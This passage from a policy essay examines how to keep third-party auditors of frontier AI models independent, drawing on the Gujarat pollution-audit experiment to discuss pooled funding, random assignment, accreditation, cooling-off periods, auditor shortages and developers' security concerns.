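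The code allows exceptions to outside testing, including for a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator in good time and cannot find one. That is reasonable in such a small field, but it means a shortage of evaluators can excuse a developer from outside testing. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but does not make clear what that means in practice. A developer could comply on paper while giving a qualified evaluator too little time or information to find much.

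Evaluators have also written their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, launched with a new standard for independent evaluations, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. Dave and colleagues say the Forum's 2025 conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and the recusal of people with a conflict of interest.

The condition on access goes further than most conflict-of-interest rules, because an honest evaluator with too little access can still produce a misleadingly reassuring report. But an evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the work to one that doesn't. A shared standard helps only if most evaluators follow it, or if regulators and customers refuse to rely on those that don't. In 2026 the Forum also endorsed placing evaluators inside AI companies and set out minimum conditions for doing so credibly.

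In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

They would add a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, this would give auditors reason to fear being caught writing a lenient report. Illinois requires nothing similar.

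The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and such organisations could gain influence or work from compulsory audits. This is a reason to look carefully at the argument for more auditing, but less of a reason to distrust the proposals for accreditation and cooling-off periods, which would restrict the evaluators themselves.

### A common fund for AI audits

Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. Such a fund could protect evaluators who offend a company. If five companies contribute equally and one leaves, the fund loses 20% of its income, whereas an evaluator that relied on that company alone would lose all of its income. The protection is weaker if contributions depend on company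 size and one company supplies half the money.

Paying evaluators from a pool also does little if each developer still picks its own evaluator. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about Gujarat, where plants that chose their own auditors would still have had a reason to look for lenient ones. A pool does not guarantee access either. OpenAI could block some of METR's conclusions even though it did not pay METR, so an evaluator paid from a pool could face the same restriction.

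The tobacco industry's research council shows the danger of letting companies run the fund they pay into. The cigarette companies pooled their money but kept control of the budget, and they shared an interest in prolonging doubt about the harms of smoking. AI companies are rivals in many ways, but they could all benefit from milder tests.

The Frontier Model Forum would therefore be a poor choice to select the evaluators or decide what they test. Its report *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the firms a lot of discretion. The Forum could still collect the money if it had no say in how the fund spent it and if members could not withdraw promised contributions.

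A government could also run the pool. Illinois already charges large AI developers for part of the cost of administering its new law. Legislators could extend that charge to cover the audits and have the state assign the auditors. This would make the system much more like Gujarat's, but auditors would then depend on the state, which might want to attract AI companies or punish a particular one. Assigning auditors at random and fixing funding several years ahead would make it harder for officials to reward or punish an auditor for its findings.

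### Too few auditors and too many secrets

Random assignment works only if there are several suitable auditors to choose from. If there are four qualified evaluators, and each has an independent 50% chance of a conflict of interest with a given developer, there is a 31% chance that at most one is eligible, which leaves nothing to randomise. Stricter conflict rules would make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller organisations could work together or subcontract parts of an audit, so that none needs every kind of expertise.

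They also want the number of auditors to grow quickly without losing quality. The Gujarat experiment suggests that adding auditors would not help by itself. More than 40 firms took part in its first year, and competition in the old system had pushed prices below the cost of an honest audit. If developers keep the right to choose, more auditors could make it easier to find a lenient one. It would be safer to change who chooses the auditor, or at least begin checking auditors' work, before the market grows much larger.

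Developers have a reasonable security objection to random assignment and frequent rotation. An auditor may see unreleased models, details of how the company protects them and plans that would interest a rival. Random assignment would require a developer to show these to an organisation it had not chosen, and frequent rotation would expose them to more organisations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests vetting evaluators, supervising them on site, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take out of the building.

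If the developer does the vetting, however, it can reject a critical auditor and call the decision a security matter. A regulator could instead approve a list of auditors in advance and let a developer object to a particular person only for stated reasons. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also mentions cooling-off periods, which would protect secrets by stopping an evaluator from going straight to a competitor. They would also make evaluation jobs less attractive, and METR already finds it hard to match the companies' pay.

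There are too few large AI developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment with them. But a regulator could have a second evaluator rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, without saying in advance which ones. This would work well for results such as how often a model completes a hacking task, but less well for a conclusion that a risk is acceptable, because two honest evaluators can disagree about what the same results mean.
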